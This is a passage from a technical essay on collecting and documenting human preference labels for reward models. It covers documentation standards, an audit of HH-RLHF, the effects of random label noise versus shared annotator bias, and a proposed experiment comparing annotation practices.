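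A project can also choose its pairs more carefully. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs to which the current reward model gave similar scores made better use of a limited budget, as did spending more of the budget in early rounds. The labels came from a program that always gave a definite preference. People are less consistent on close calls, so the advantage may be smaller with human annotators, and a second opinion may be worth paying for on these pairs.

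*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends that annotators put more effort into each label when human labels are scarce, by picking the best of several responses instead of the better of two. The paper says this takes log₂N comparisons, or three for eight responses. A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven comparisons over three rounds, so the extra effort is greater than the paper suggests.

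*Minority Reports* (2025) proposes saving money on repeated annotation by predicting which annotators' answers would be in the minority and not collecting them. This makes sense for its example of labelling pedestrians in images from a car's camera, but in a preference project it would prevent dissent from being recorded.

Repeated labels are more valuable for measurement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when testing whether one model really outperforms another on a fixed budget, using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can make the results more reproducible. This conflicts with the study of system rankings, probably because the tests and data differ, so an evaluation team should simulate its own case before choosing how to split its budget.

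Even a team that wants to learn vote shares can train on pairs with few labels. Halpern and colleagues prove that having only n annotators per pair adds the same amount to the expected error of every candidate set of reward models, so it does not change which set is best on average. The amount is the average of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share of people who prefer one response. For an evenly divided population, it is 0.25 with one annotator, 0.0625 with four and 0.01 with 25. The team could therefore collect one label for most of its training pairs and 25 for a few hundred test pairs, to check whether a predicted 60% is really 60%. It would also need a second label on a random sample of the training pairs to measure agreement and find the guidelines that need revising.

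## Documenting how the labels were produced

People who download a preference dataset usually get the labels but little information about how they were produced. If the chosen responses are mostly the longer ones, users can't tell from the labels whether the guidelines asked for detail, a few prolific annotators liked long answers, or the team filtered out pairs in which the short answer won. Linguists deal with this problem by publishing their guidelines with the corpus and filling in a standard description of the dataset. A preference dataset needs both, as well as a record for each label.

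### Published guidelines, data statements and datasheets

Published guidelines let users check whether an unexpected label is deliberate or a mistake. For example, someone who finds "linguistics" marked as singular in the Penn Treebank can look it up in Santorini's manual and learn that the label follows the guidelines.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, observed that papers introducing a dataset usually explained the annotation process carefully but rarely described the annotators beyond calling them experts or crowdworkers. They proposed that every dataset come with a data statement. It explains why the creators chose the texts, what variety of the language the texts are in and in what situation people produced them. It also gives the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class of the speakers, the annotators and the people who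 wrote the annotation guidelines. A user can then judge whether a system trained on the data is likely to suit a different population. For example, most of InstructGPT's annotators were young, which would matter to a company building an assistant for pensioners.

The 2018 form had no entry for the guidelines or for agreement figures. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) added links to both, a list of known errors, and an account of which labels a program had produced. The guide also covers text written by a program, and suggests describing the speakers in that program's training data. For chatbot responses, this would mean describing much of the internet, and the model's name and settings would be more informative to a user.

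*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a datasheet for any kind of dataset, modeled on the sheets that list each electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. Its questions cover why the dataset exists, what crowdworkers earned, what errors the data contains, which uses to avoid and who will maintain it. The question of whether the team saved the raw data is especially useful for preference datasets, because the answer shows whether the individual votes behind a majority label still exist.

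Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were placed with the relevant stage of the work than when they were grouped in a separate section. The researchers oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reflect on their choices as they write.

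Written paragraphs make sense for describing a whole dataset, but nobody can write a thoughtful one about each of 100,000 labels. These forms also include little about how a team checked its labels. Klie and colleagues reviewed several documentation checklists and found none aimed at quality management as a whole.

### A record for each label

Labelling software already handles most of the information that a later user would need, and could save it with each label:

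- the version of the guidelines and the exact question the annotator saw
- the model that wrote each response, with its sampling settings, such as how much randomness it used
- which response appeared first
- a code for the annotator, and the date
- each annotator's own answer, including its strength
- ties, skipped pairs and pairs in which both responses were bad
- the rule under which the team removed a pair
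- any adjudicator's decision, with the reason

For the tenant's question about her deposit, the record might show that annotator 17 used version 2 of the guidelines, saw Response B first and rated Response A slightly better. It might also show that an adjudicator later changed the label to B because A gave the wrong deadline.

Documentation can't make up for data that a project never collected. Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset must contain before anyone can test whether its labels reflect real preferences. Besides repeated items, a project needs reworded versions of the same items to test whether wording sways annotators, and a random order to test whether position does. To test whether annotators understand "helpful" differently, it needs several items about the same quality and data on the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms for their experiments because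 more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or dates that such tests require.

### An audit of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a good dataset to check against this list because Anthropic described its collection in detail and researchers still train on it. Each entry in the preference files pairs a chosen conversation with a rejected one. Most other information about the data comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes the dataset as a whole.

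| Field | What a user can recover | An analysis the gap prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline version | The general instructions, but not the version behind each label | Testing whether a change in the instructions changed workers' choices |
| Response models and settings | The type of model used in each phase, but not which model wrote each response | Testing whether workers favoured one model's style |
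| Presentation order | Nothing | Measuring a preference for the first response |
| Annotator code and date | Nothing for individual labels | Testing a reward model on people whose labels it has never seen |
| Individual answers | The direction of one worker's choice, but not its strength | Training only on strong preferences |
| Ties and skips | That Anthropic left out ties and the weakest preferences | Estimating how often the two responses were about equally good |
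| Filtering rules | The rule on weak preferences, and that Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor work | Checking how the exclusions changed the data |
| Adjudication | No rulings on individual pairs; the Slack discussions are not public | Telling a worker's own view from a ruling by the researchers |

Some of the missing fields, such as presentation order, would have been easy to record. Suppose workers judged 10,000 pairs with the responses in random order. If position had no effect, they would choose the first response about 5,000 times, and chance would rarely move that figure by more than 100. A count of 5,300 would be clear evidence of a bias toward the first response. This check requires one extra bit of data per pair, and it is impossible if the file stores only "chosen" and "rejected".

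The models are better documented. Anthropic collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an early model, 52,000 with a system that usually generated 16 responses and used a preference model to select among them, and 22,000 with models already trained on human feedback. The released helpfulness files keep these phases apart, so a user can compare them. But in the last phase Anthropic often ran several models at once and updated them roughly every week, and a user can't tell which model wrote a given response. The workforce also changed during the project, and Anthropic thought the quality of the workers had probably improved. A difference between phases could come from the models or from the workers, and a user can't separate the two without annotator codes.

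In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, which they believed was the first outside audit of a preference dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) had to recover some of the missing information by reading the data. They grouped the workers' attempts to provoke the model under ten topics, which ranged from violence and theft to harmless prompts, such as a question about what to write in alphabet soup. The data has no label for severity, so training gives that question the same weight as a prompt about violent crime.

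They then read 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations marked as the more harmless of a pair. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5%, it was harmless because it had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and counted as "harmless" only because the alternative was worse. If workers had been able to mark both as bad, Anthropic would have had much of this information from the start.

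The audit also shows how easily users can misread a label when the original question isn't stored with it. Chehbouni and colleagues correctly report that workers had to pick the *more* harmful response, but later explain the nonsense answers by saying that annotators preferred to select a failed response over a toxic one. The workers had selected the toxic response, as instructed, which left the failed one. Because each conversation continued from the more harmful response, some of the harm the auditors found may lie in earlier turns, which are the same in both versions of a pair.

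### Labels that anyone can recompute

An October 2026 study takes record-keeping much further. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, store every intermediate decision behind a label, so that anyone can work the label out again. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reads the prompt and records its topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user gives an educational reason or asks for step-by-step instructions. All responses to that prompt share these answers.
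2. The same model records four attributes of each response, including whether it mainly refuses and whether it gives useful information.
3. Eight written rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts.
4. A fixed ranking decides which response wins. Helpful compliance is best, followed by justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

If the verdicts are equal, or no rule covers one of the responses, the pair gets no label. Lyu and Rahmani used a program to prove that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts. They labeled 465 of the 481 pairs and could reproduce all 465 labels from the stored attributes and rules without querying the language model.

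However, a reproducible label can still be wrong. Suppose a student writes, "For my chemistry class, explain why some cleaning products are dangerous to mix." One response explains and the other refuses. The topic is sensitive, but the student has an educational reason and hasn't asked for instructions. Under the rules, the explanation is therefore helpful and the refusal unjustified, so the explanation wins. Now suppose the model wrongly records that the student asked for step-by-step instructions. Under the same rules, the explanation is now harmful and the refusal justified, so the refusal wins, and recomputing the label repeats the error.

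Mistakes of this kind were common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model's prompt attributes with the most common answer from six people on 200 prompts. With ties and failed outputs excluded, the model matched that answer on 76% of prompts for step-by-step instructions, and all 43 of its errors were false alarms, like the one in the example. It matched on 78% for educational framing and 100% for fictional framing. For eight prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of classifying them. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm, so the failure rate was 4% overall but 36% on some of the most sensitive prompts. Nobody checked the response attributes against human judgement.

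The rules can also be wrong. They count any informative answer to a request for dangerous instructions as harmful compliance, even if the information is a safe alternative.

Lyu and Rahmani recomputed the labels using prompt attributes from two other language models. Using one model's attributes reversed 46 of the 465 labels, and using the other's reversed 40. Changing the model can therefore reverse about a tenth of the labels even when the rules stay the same.

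To test whether the labelling method affects training, they trained Gemma-4-12B-it, a 12-billion-parameter model, on 443 of the pairs under three sets of labels. They then counted how often it refused safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and how often it refused toxic prompts. The figures for the trained models are averages of five runs.

| Labels used in training | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
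|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Rules, with prompt attributes shared between responses | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Rules, with prompt attributes assigned separately for each response | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Direct verdicts from the language model | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The responses were identical in all three sets, so the way a project produces its labels can change a model's behaviour. But Lyu and Rahmani used pairs that their own method had selected, which favours that method. About 80% of the 465 pairs rewarded a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to refuse less. A program counted refusals by looking for fixed patterns in the first 400 characters, so the counts don't show whether the answers were useful or safe.

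The stored steps are most useful when people disagree about a particular label. A reader who thinks the student deserved an explanation can find the attribute that caused the error, correct it and recompute the label for every pair that used that prompt, which they couldn't do if only the label had been stored.

### What disclosure schemes ask for

Public disclosure schemes require much less detail than this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template covers data used for fine-tuning and alignment, but mainly covers where data came from. The Act calls for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed, such as a list of the main data collections. A developer could name HH-RLHF in such a list without providing any of the information in the audit table.

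The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, comes closer. The first edition, in 2023, covered disclosures about the people who produce data, including their wages, where they live and the instructions they receive. These disclosures concern the workforce as a whole, so a developer could make all of them and outsiders might still not know which instructions applied to a particular label.

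### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Annotator privacy is a serious reason to hold some of this information back. Bender and Friedman accept that it may rule out publishing certain details, especially for small groups, and suggest giving ranges and asking annotators for permission. The 2021 guide by Bender and colleagues recommends reporting demographics for the dataset as a whole rather than for each person. PRISM reports them for each person because its purpose was to link ratings to the people who gave them.

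A random code for each annotator reveals less than a profile, but it could still expose someone by linking everything they typed. This would be a risk for HH-RLHF, because its workers wrote their own side of the conversations and a small group of them produced most of the early data. A project could publish codes when annotators only judge other people's prompts, and keep them for approved researchers when annotators write about their own lives. If it publishes codes but reports demographics only in total, users can still test a reward model on annotators whose labels it wasn't trained on, but they can't study how age or nationality affects the labels.

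Companies have reasons for secrecy besides the limits in their vendor contracts. For example, the sampling settings could reveal something about an unreleased model. But a company can describe data without releasing it. The 2021 guide asks for a public data statement even when the dataset is proprietary, with the sensitive parts left out. Secrecy is also no reason to skip the internal record, because the staff who train next year's model may have to decide whether to reuse this year's labels, and they will have the same questions as an outsider.

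Expense is a weaker objection for most of the fields. The labelling software must already track which response it put first and who is logged in, so saving this takes almost no extra work, whereas reconstructing it later may be impossible. Writing reasons for adjudications and labelling repeated items both take people's time. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full checks would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset. They consider it an open question how little checking would be enough to improve the data noticeably.

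### Whether users act on documentation

Even good documentation may not change how people use a dataset. Anthropic warned in its paper that asking workers for the more harmful response had made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless, and advised others to ask for the less harmful one instead. By the time of the 2024 audit, the dataset had been cited more than 1,000 times and used to train over 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed the 100 most influential papers that cite it. They report that the literature presents some of the dataset's own limitations as an unavoidable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. This suggests that a caution in a long paper has limited influence. It doesn't prove that users ignored the warning, since some may have corrected for the problem or needed a familiar dataset for comparison.

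Making documentation compulsory might help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations register only training datasets that have a datasheet. This rule would make dataset creators write datasheets, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone reads them. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether people find more errors when they can see the recorded steps.

There is clearer evidence that keeping the underlying data makes new research possible, since Zhang and colleagues' study of disputed pairs depended on saved individual labels. Fields stored with each label are also easier to use than a written warning. If the file records the guideline version for each label, a developer who learns that version 1 was faulty can remove every label made under it with one line of code.

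## Whether better annotation changes what the model learns

Better guidelines can raise agreement and adjudication can correct mistakes, but how much they improve the model depends on which errors they remove. A reward model usually still learns the right preferences when annotators make random errors, though with less confidence, but it also learns any bias the annotators share.

### Random errors and shared bias

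Suppose 80% of careful annotators would choose response A, but each annotator clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. If p is the share who would choose A and e is the error rate, the share of labels favouring A is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

In this case the share is 0.74. A stays ahead as long as e is below one half, but higher error rates shrink the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model would fit, and a project needs more labels to make up for the lost information. The last column of the table uses the (1 − 2e)² rule from learning theory.

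| Random error rate | Labels favouring A | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed to match one error-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.12 | 100 |

More labels do not help with a shared bias. Suppose annotators respond to quality but also like long answers. If Δq is the difference in quality between two responses, ΔL is the difference in length, and b is how strongly annotators favour length, then:

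P(A beats B) = σ(Δq + bΔL)

A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by giving each response a reward of q + bL. If A is better by 1 unit of reward but B's extra length is worth 1.5, A wins only 38% of the time. Extra labels would only make the estimate of that 38% more precise. Reinforcement learning can increase the harm, because it is often easier for a language model to write a longer answer than a better one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the general problem that training against a flawed reward model amplifies its errors.

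Computational linguists reached similar conclusions in the 2000s. Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argued that machine learning can tolerate low agreement if the disagreements look like random noise, but that a program will learn any pattern in them as if it were real. If the test labels contain the same pattern, the program's score will be too high, even when agreement is above 0.8. Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assumed that annotators label easy items reliably and follow their own leanings on hard ones, which would concentrate the errors in the hard items.

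Preference data probably behaves the same way. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread part of HH-RLHF and found pairs in which both responses were harmful or wrong. Without a "both are bad" option, annotators had to choose at random or rely on an unimportant detail. Random choices only add noise, but if the detail is usually length or tone, these pairs add a bias.

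### Experiments with added errors

To test the effect of random errors, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs from HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and two other datasets. The reward models' accuracy held up fairly well, but their predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as the formula predicts. The probabilities for HH-RLHF fell faster than most. This may mean that its labels already contained more errors, but HH-RLHF also has more pairs of similar responses, which could explain the faster fall too.

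*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measures how label errors affect the trained language model. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each 10-percentage-point increase in errors lowered the model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. The steeper drop at high error rates fits the table above, where the number of labels needed quadruples between 40% and 45%.

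The true error rate in such experiments is often higher than the stated one. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), for example, randomly flips 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and in OpenAI's summarization data. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%.

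Accuracy can also be a poor measure of the damage from labeling errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) randomly flipped some of the labels that annotators had used to record which of two response pairs showed the stronger preference. With one training method, accuracy at picking the better response rose slightly as errors increased, while the other measures got worse. Tests of annotation quality should therefore evaluate the trained model's outputs as well as accuracy.

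### Guidelines and tools in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the closest thing to a controlled test of annotation practice. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks, then added preference pairs that annotators had checked under one of three conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with no added pairs | 71.0 | – |
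| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair, written by a language model | 72.1 | 0.7 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 2.1 |

Guidelines alone may not explain the 0.7-point gain. Annotators received each guideline with the task category, a list of qualities users would want, and an estimate of how objective and controversial the question was. Each condition also used a different set of pairs. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found differences of up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could account for most of the gain.

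It is much less likely to account for the 2.1-point gain from the full protocol. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had an AI model run any code. These checks can reverse a label, as looking up the deadline did for the tenant's question about her deposit. An annotator whose guideline is "prefer the accurate response" still has to find out which response is accurate.

Still, the final step changed more than the tools. The protocol included further written guidance for each type of task, and annotators probably spent longer on each pair. Some may have adopted an assistant's opinion, although the rules forbade relying on one completely. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, so they may have improved with practice. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, which favours labels from people who looked things up. Language models also labelled more data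 using the human-labelled pairs as examples, so part of the gain could have come from better AI labels.

All these scores are for reward models. The researchers did not train a language model under each condition, but they did use their finished reward models for reinforcement learning. A version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four tests of chat ability beforehand, 40.9 after training with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 31.6 after training with an older one of the same size. Better preference data can evidently matter a great deal to the final model, since training with the older reward model lowered the average score. However, the new reward model learned from 26 million pairs and the older one from far fewer, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from careful annotation and how much from scale.

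### Correcting labels that follow a pattern

If patterned errors do the most damage, a project could look for the patterns and correct only the labels that fit them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven datasets for such patterns. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learned to represent the difference between two responses with about four features from a list of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

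The datasets often contradicted each other. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Mixing these datasets would therefore combine incompatible standards.

Movva and colleagues also found that HH-RLHF's workers tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or avoided a direct answer. But Anthropic had praised an admission of uncertainty in its flight-price example, so the workers departed from the instructions here, as they had with broken links.

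Guidelines can't explain all the conflicts, because the datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the responses they compared were different. PRISM's came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content. This affects what the datasets can record, because annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies between the responses.

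The researchers then tried to correct LMArena's dislike of refusals. They found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused and the other usually contained unsafe content, and reversed up to 1,000 labels. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the right response on 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. After the reversals, it picked the right one on 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. Random guessing would score 25%, so random errors could hardly explain the original 8.9%, and the original model must have learned a preference for unsafe answers.

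The "37% safety gain" in the paper's abstract is a gain of 37 percentage points in a reward model's accuracy, and the corrected model was still wrong more than half the time. Nobody used it to train a language model. The researchers picked the pairs most relevant to the safety questions and used a rule to reverse the preference in every one, with no human relabelling. The result therefore shows the benefit of correcting a known fault, not of better annotation in general.

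Other researchers have used reward models to choose which labels to reverse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reversed the 20% of labels with the least support from reward models, which improved performance on validation data. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested how such reversals affect a language model. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summarization data that conflicted with its predictions. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those of the same model before DPO.

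| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| A quarter or a fifth reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, two win rates can differ by about 2 points by chance, so only the gain on HH-RLHF is convincing. That gain is in the trained model's behaviour, but nobody checked whether people would agree with the reversed labels, and the AI judge might share any bias the reward model had learned.

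*Skywork-Reward-V2* includes the missing check, a comparison of automatic label reversals with human judgment. When two ordinary reward models chose which labels to reverse, people agreed with only 57% and 61% of the reversals, not much better than chance. They agreed with 88% when the reward model had learned only from human-verified labels, and with 92% when the researchers combined that model with their best other model. Automatic correction therefore seems to work well only when it relies on carefully labelled data. The people who judged the reversals may have shared the annotators' standards, which would somewhat inflate these figures.

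### Comparing one dataset with another

Reward models trained on HelpSteer2, which had several annotators per item and defined every score in words, have scored well, but careful annotation may not be the reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) cites results on a benchmark of difficult chat comparisons. Reward models built on Llama-3-70B scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, but no higher than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, the first HelpSteer or a volunteer-written dataset called Open Assistant. The paper attributes such low scores to poor labels. However, the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, and newer responses may have prepared the models better for the benchmark.

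HelpSteer2's advantage doesn't appear in every comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained one reward model on each of about 40 public datasets or mixtures, using the same method each time. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6 across seven benchmarks, while the one trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset several times larger and labelled by GPT-4, averaged 68.8. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. The model trained on a set of LMArena votes had the best score on a test of human preferences, at 69.4, but averaged only 61.7 overall.

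The reward model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data had the lowest average, 44.8. On the test of human preferences, it was right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Random errors would push its accuracy toward 50% but not below it, so the model had probably learned to reward something that people in the test disliked, perhaps evasive answers.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public DPO datasets, using an independent reward model to check whether the chosen response was better. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels. They then removed the pairs where it disagreed with the label and trained two language models on the rest. The table shows the change in each model's average score on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

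| Dataset | Change for Llama-3.1-8B | Change for Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| ORPO | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| HelpSteer | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.46 | +0.71 |

All ten changes are positive, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But removing pairs also changes the mix of topics and leaves clearer contrasts between responses, and the researchers did not compare this with removing the same number of pairs at random. The tests also mostly measure whether answers are correct rather than whether people prefer them.

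Djuhera and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they pooled all five datasets and filtered them only by the reward model's scores. The Llama model then averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 after training on unfiltered TuluDPO. It reached 56.0 when they also selected for well-written prompts and a good balance of tasks. A project that spends its whole budget on labels may therefore neglect prompts that matter just as much.

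The most useful comparison of labels in these studies comes from Wang and colleagues, who had annotators rate two responses to each prompt, choose between them, mark the strength of the choice and explain it. Because the prompts and responses were the same for every kind of label, the researchers could compare what each kind contributed. Reward models trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, an older benchmark for reward models, and those trained on plain choices scored 91.5. Giving strong preferences more weight raised the score for choices to 92.7, but another way of using strength brought no gain. Explanations did not help as training material, since models that learned to explain their choice scored 88.1 and models that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0.

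These are again reward-model scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows that when reward models improve from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same.

### Scale, robust losses and AI labels

Careful annotation would matter less if a cheaper option, such as collecting more data, gave the same result. More data does compensate for random errors, but Skywork's 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain. Combining all the public datasets in its comparison gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single mixture. Adding data helped much more after curation, and the largest gains came in a stage with no new human labels, when reward models trained on earlier human judgements filtered millions of pairs.

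Another option is a robust loss, a training formula designed to tolerate wrong labels. If the random error rate is known, the formula for random errors can be run backwards:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

A developer who observes a share of 0.74 and knows that the error rate is 0.10 can recover the original share of 0.80. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) is one of several recent papers that try to remove the effect of label errors from reward modelling and DPO. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a robust method, DPO-PRO, beat ordinary DPO as the researchers added more errors, but ordinary DPO did better when they added none. A developer who doesn't know the error rate could therefore choose the wrong method.

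Robust losses also do little against a shared bias, because the labels look consistent and the formula has no inconsistency to correct. Changing the loss hasn't reliably produced better reward models in practice either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares several models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter base, and all the versions with modified losses had lower average scores than the original.

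AI labels are the most serious alternative to human annotation. When Xu and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels, win rates were 49.2% on HH-RLHF and 59.2% on summarization, compared with 51.0% and 59.4% for the original human labels. These differences are too small to show which labels are better. Yeh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tao and Li in which feedback from weak language models matched or exceeded human labels. An AI label may well be as good as one quick label from a crowdworker.

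Careful human labels still seem to help, but the experiment by Xu and colleagues supports choosing the right pairs to check more than it supports human judgement. They had GPT-4o label every pair, then replaced 6 to 7% of its labels with "human" labels from the dataset, on pairs that were difficult for a reward model. Win rates rose to 58.1% and 62.3%, compared with 52.5% and 59.8% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen labels. The evidence for human judgement is weaker because a reward model had already reversed a fifth or a quarter of the dataset's "human" labels.

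Skywork's comparison used real annotators. Filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and giving those models similar human-labelled pairs as examples added another 0.9. After eight rounds of curation, the reward model scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, the annotators produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, less than half a percent of the 26 million curated pairs. This suggests spending heavily on a small set of excellent labels that can guide and check AI annotators. The AI annotators in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the human contribution may now be smaller.

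### An experiment to separate the practices

None of these studies changes one annotation practice at a time and measures the effect on a trained language model. An experiment could do so with 6,000 prompts, each with two responses shown in random order. Researchers would randomly assign annotators to six conditions, all covering the same pairs. Each condition needs its own annotators, because people who have read detailed guidelines can't forget them.

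| Condition | What annotators get | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the question "Which response is better?" | – |
| B | Detailed guidelines | A |
| C | Guidelines, plus training with feedback | B |
| D | Guidelines, plus search tools and a duty to check facts | B and E |
| E | Guidelines, plus as much time as in D but no tools | B |
| F | Guidelines, plus a second label and adjudication of disputes | B |

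The researchers would train reward models on all 6,000 pairs from each condition to measure how much a practice improves the data. To find out whether the practice is worth the money, they would train again on as many pairs as a fixed budget could buy. If a label with guidelines costs 50 cents and an adjudicated one costs $1.25, then $2,500 buys 5,000 pairs in condition B and 2,000 in condition F. They can draw these subsets at random from the existing labels, without further annotation. They should use at least 20 annotators per condition and repeat each training run several times, so that one unusual annotator or lucky run doesn't decide the result.

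One more comparison would test Reidsma and Carletta's argument. Suppose the labels in condition A differ from the fact-checked labels in condition D on 20% of pairs. The researchers could copy D's labels and reverse a random 20% of them. A and the copy would then differ from D equally often, but only A's differences could follow a pattern. If models trained on the copy did better, the kind of error would matter more than the number of errors.

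The test labels shouldn't come from any of the six conditions, because a reward model would have an advantage on labels made by its own rules. Better tests include questions with known answers, pairs that give the same content at different lengths, and choices by users who have never seen the guidelines. The researchers would also train a language model from each set of labels, using the same method. They would count each model's factual errors, measure the length of its answers, and ask users to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Distinguishing a 53% win rate from 50% would take about 2,200 comparisons.

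The theory predicts that training annotators will mostly reduce slips, which would widen the reward gaps but reverse few preferences. It also predicts that checking facts will reverse preferences wherever the more attractive response is wrong, and that detailed guidelines will help most when they direct attention to something annotators would otherwise miss. If some pairs appeared twice, the same data could also show whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model, which nobody has tested. At an average of 75 cents per pair, annotation for all six conditions would cost about $27,000, compared with the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller commercial contract.
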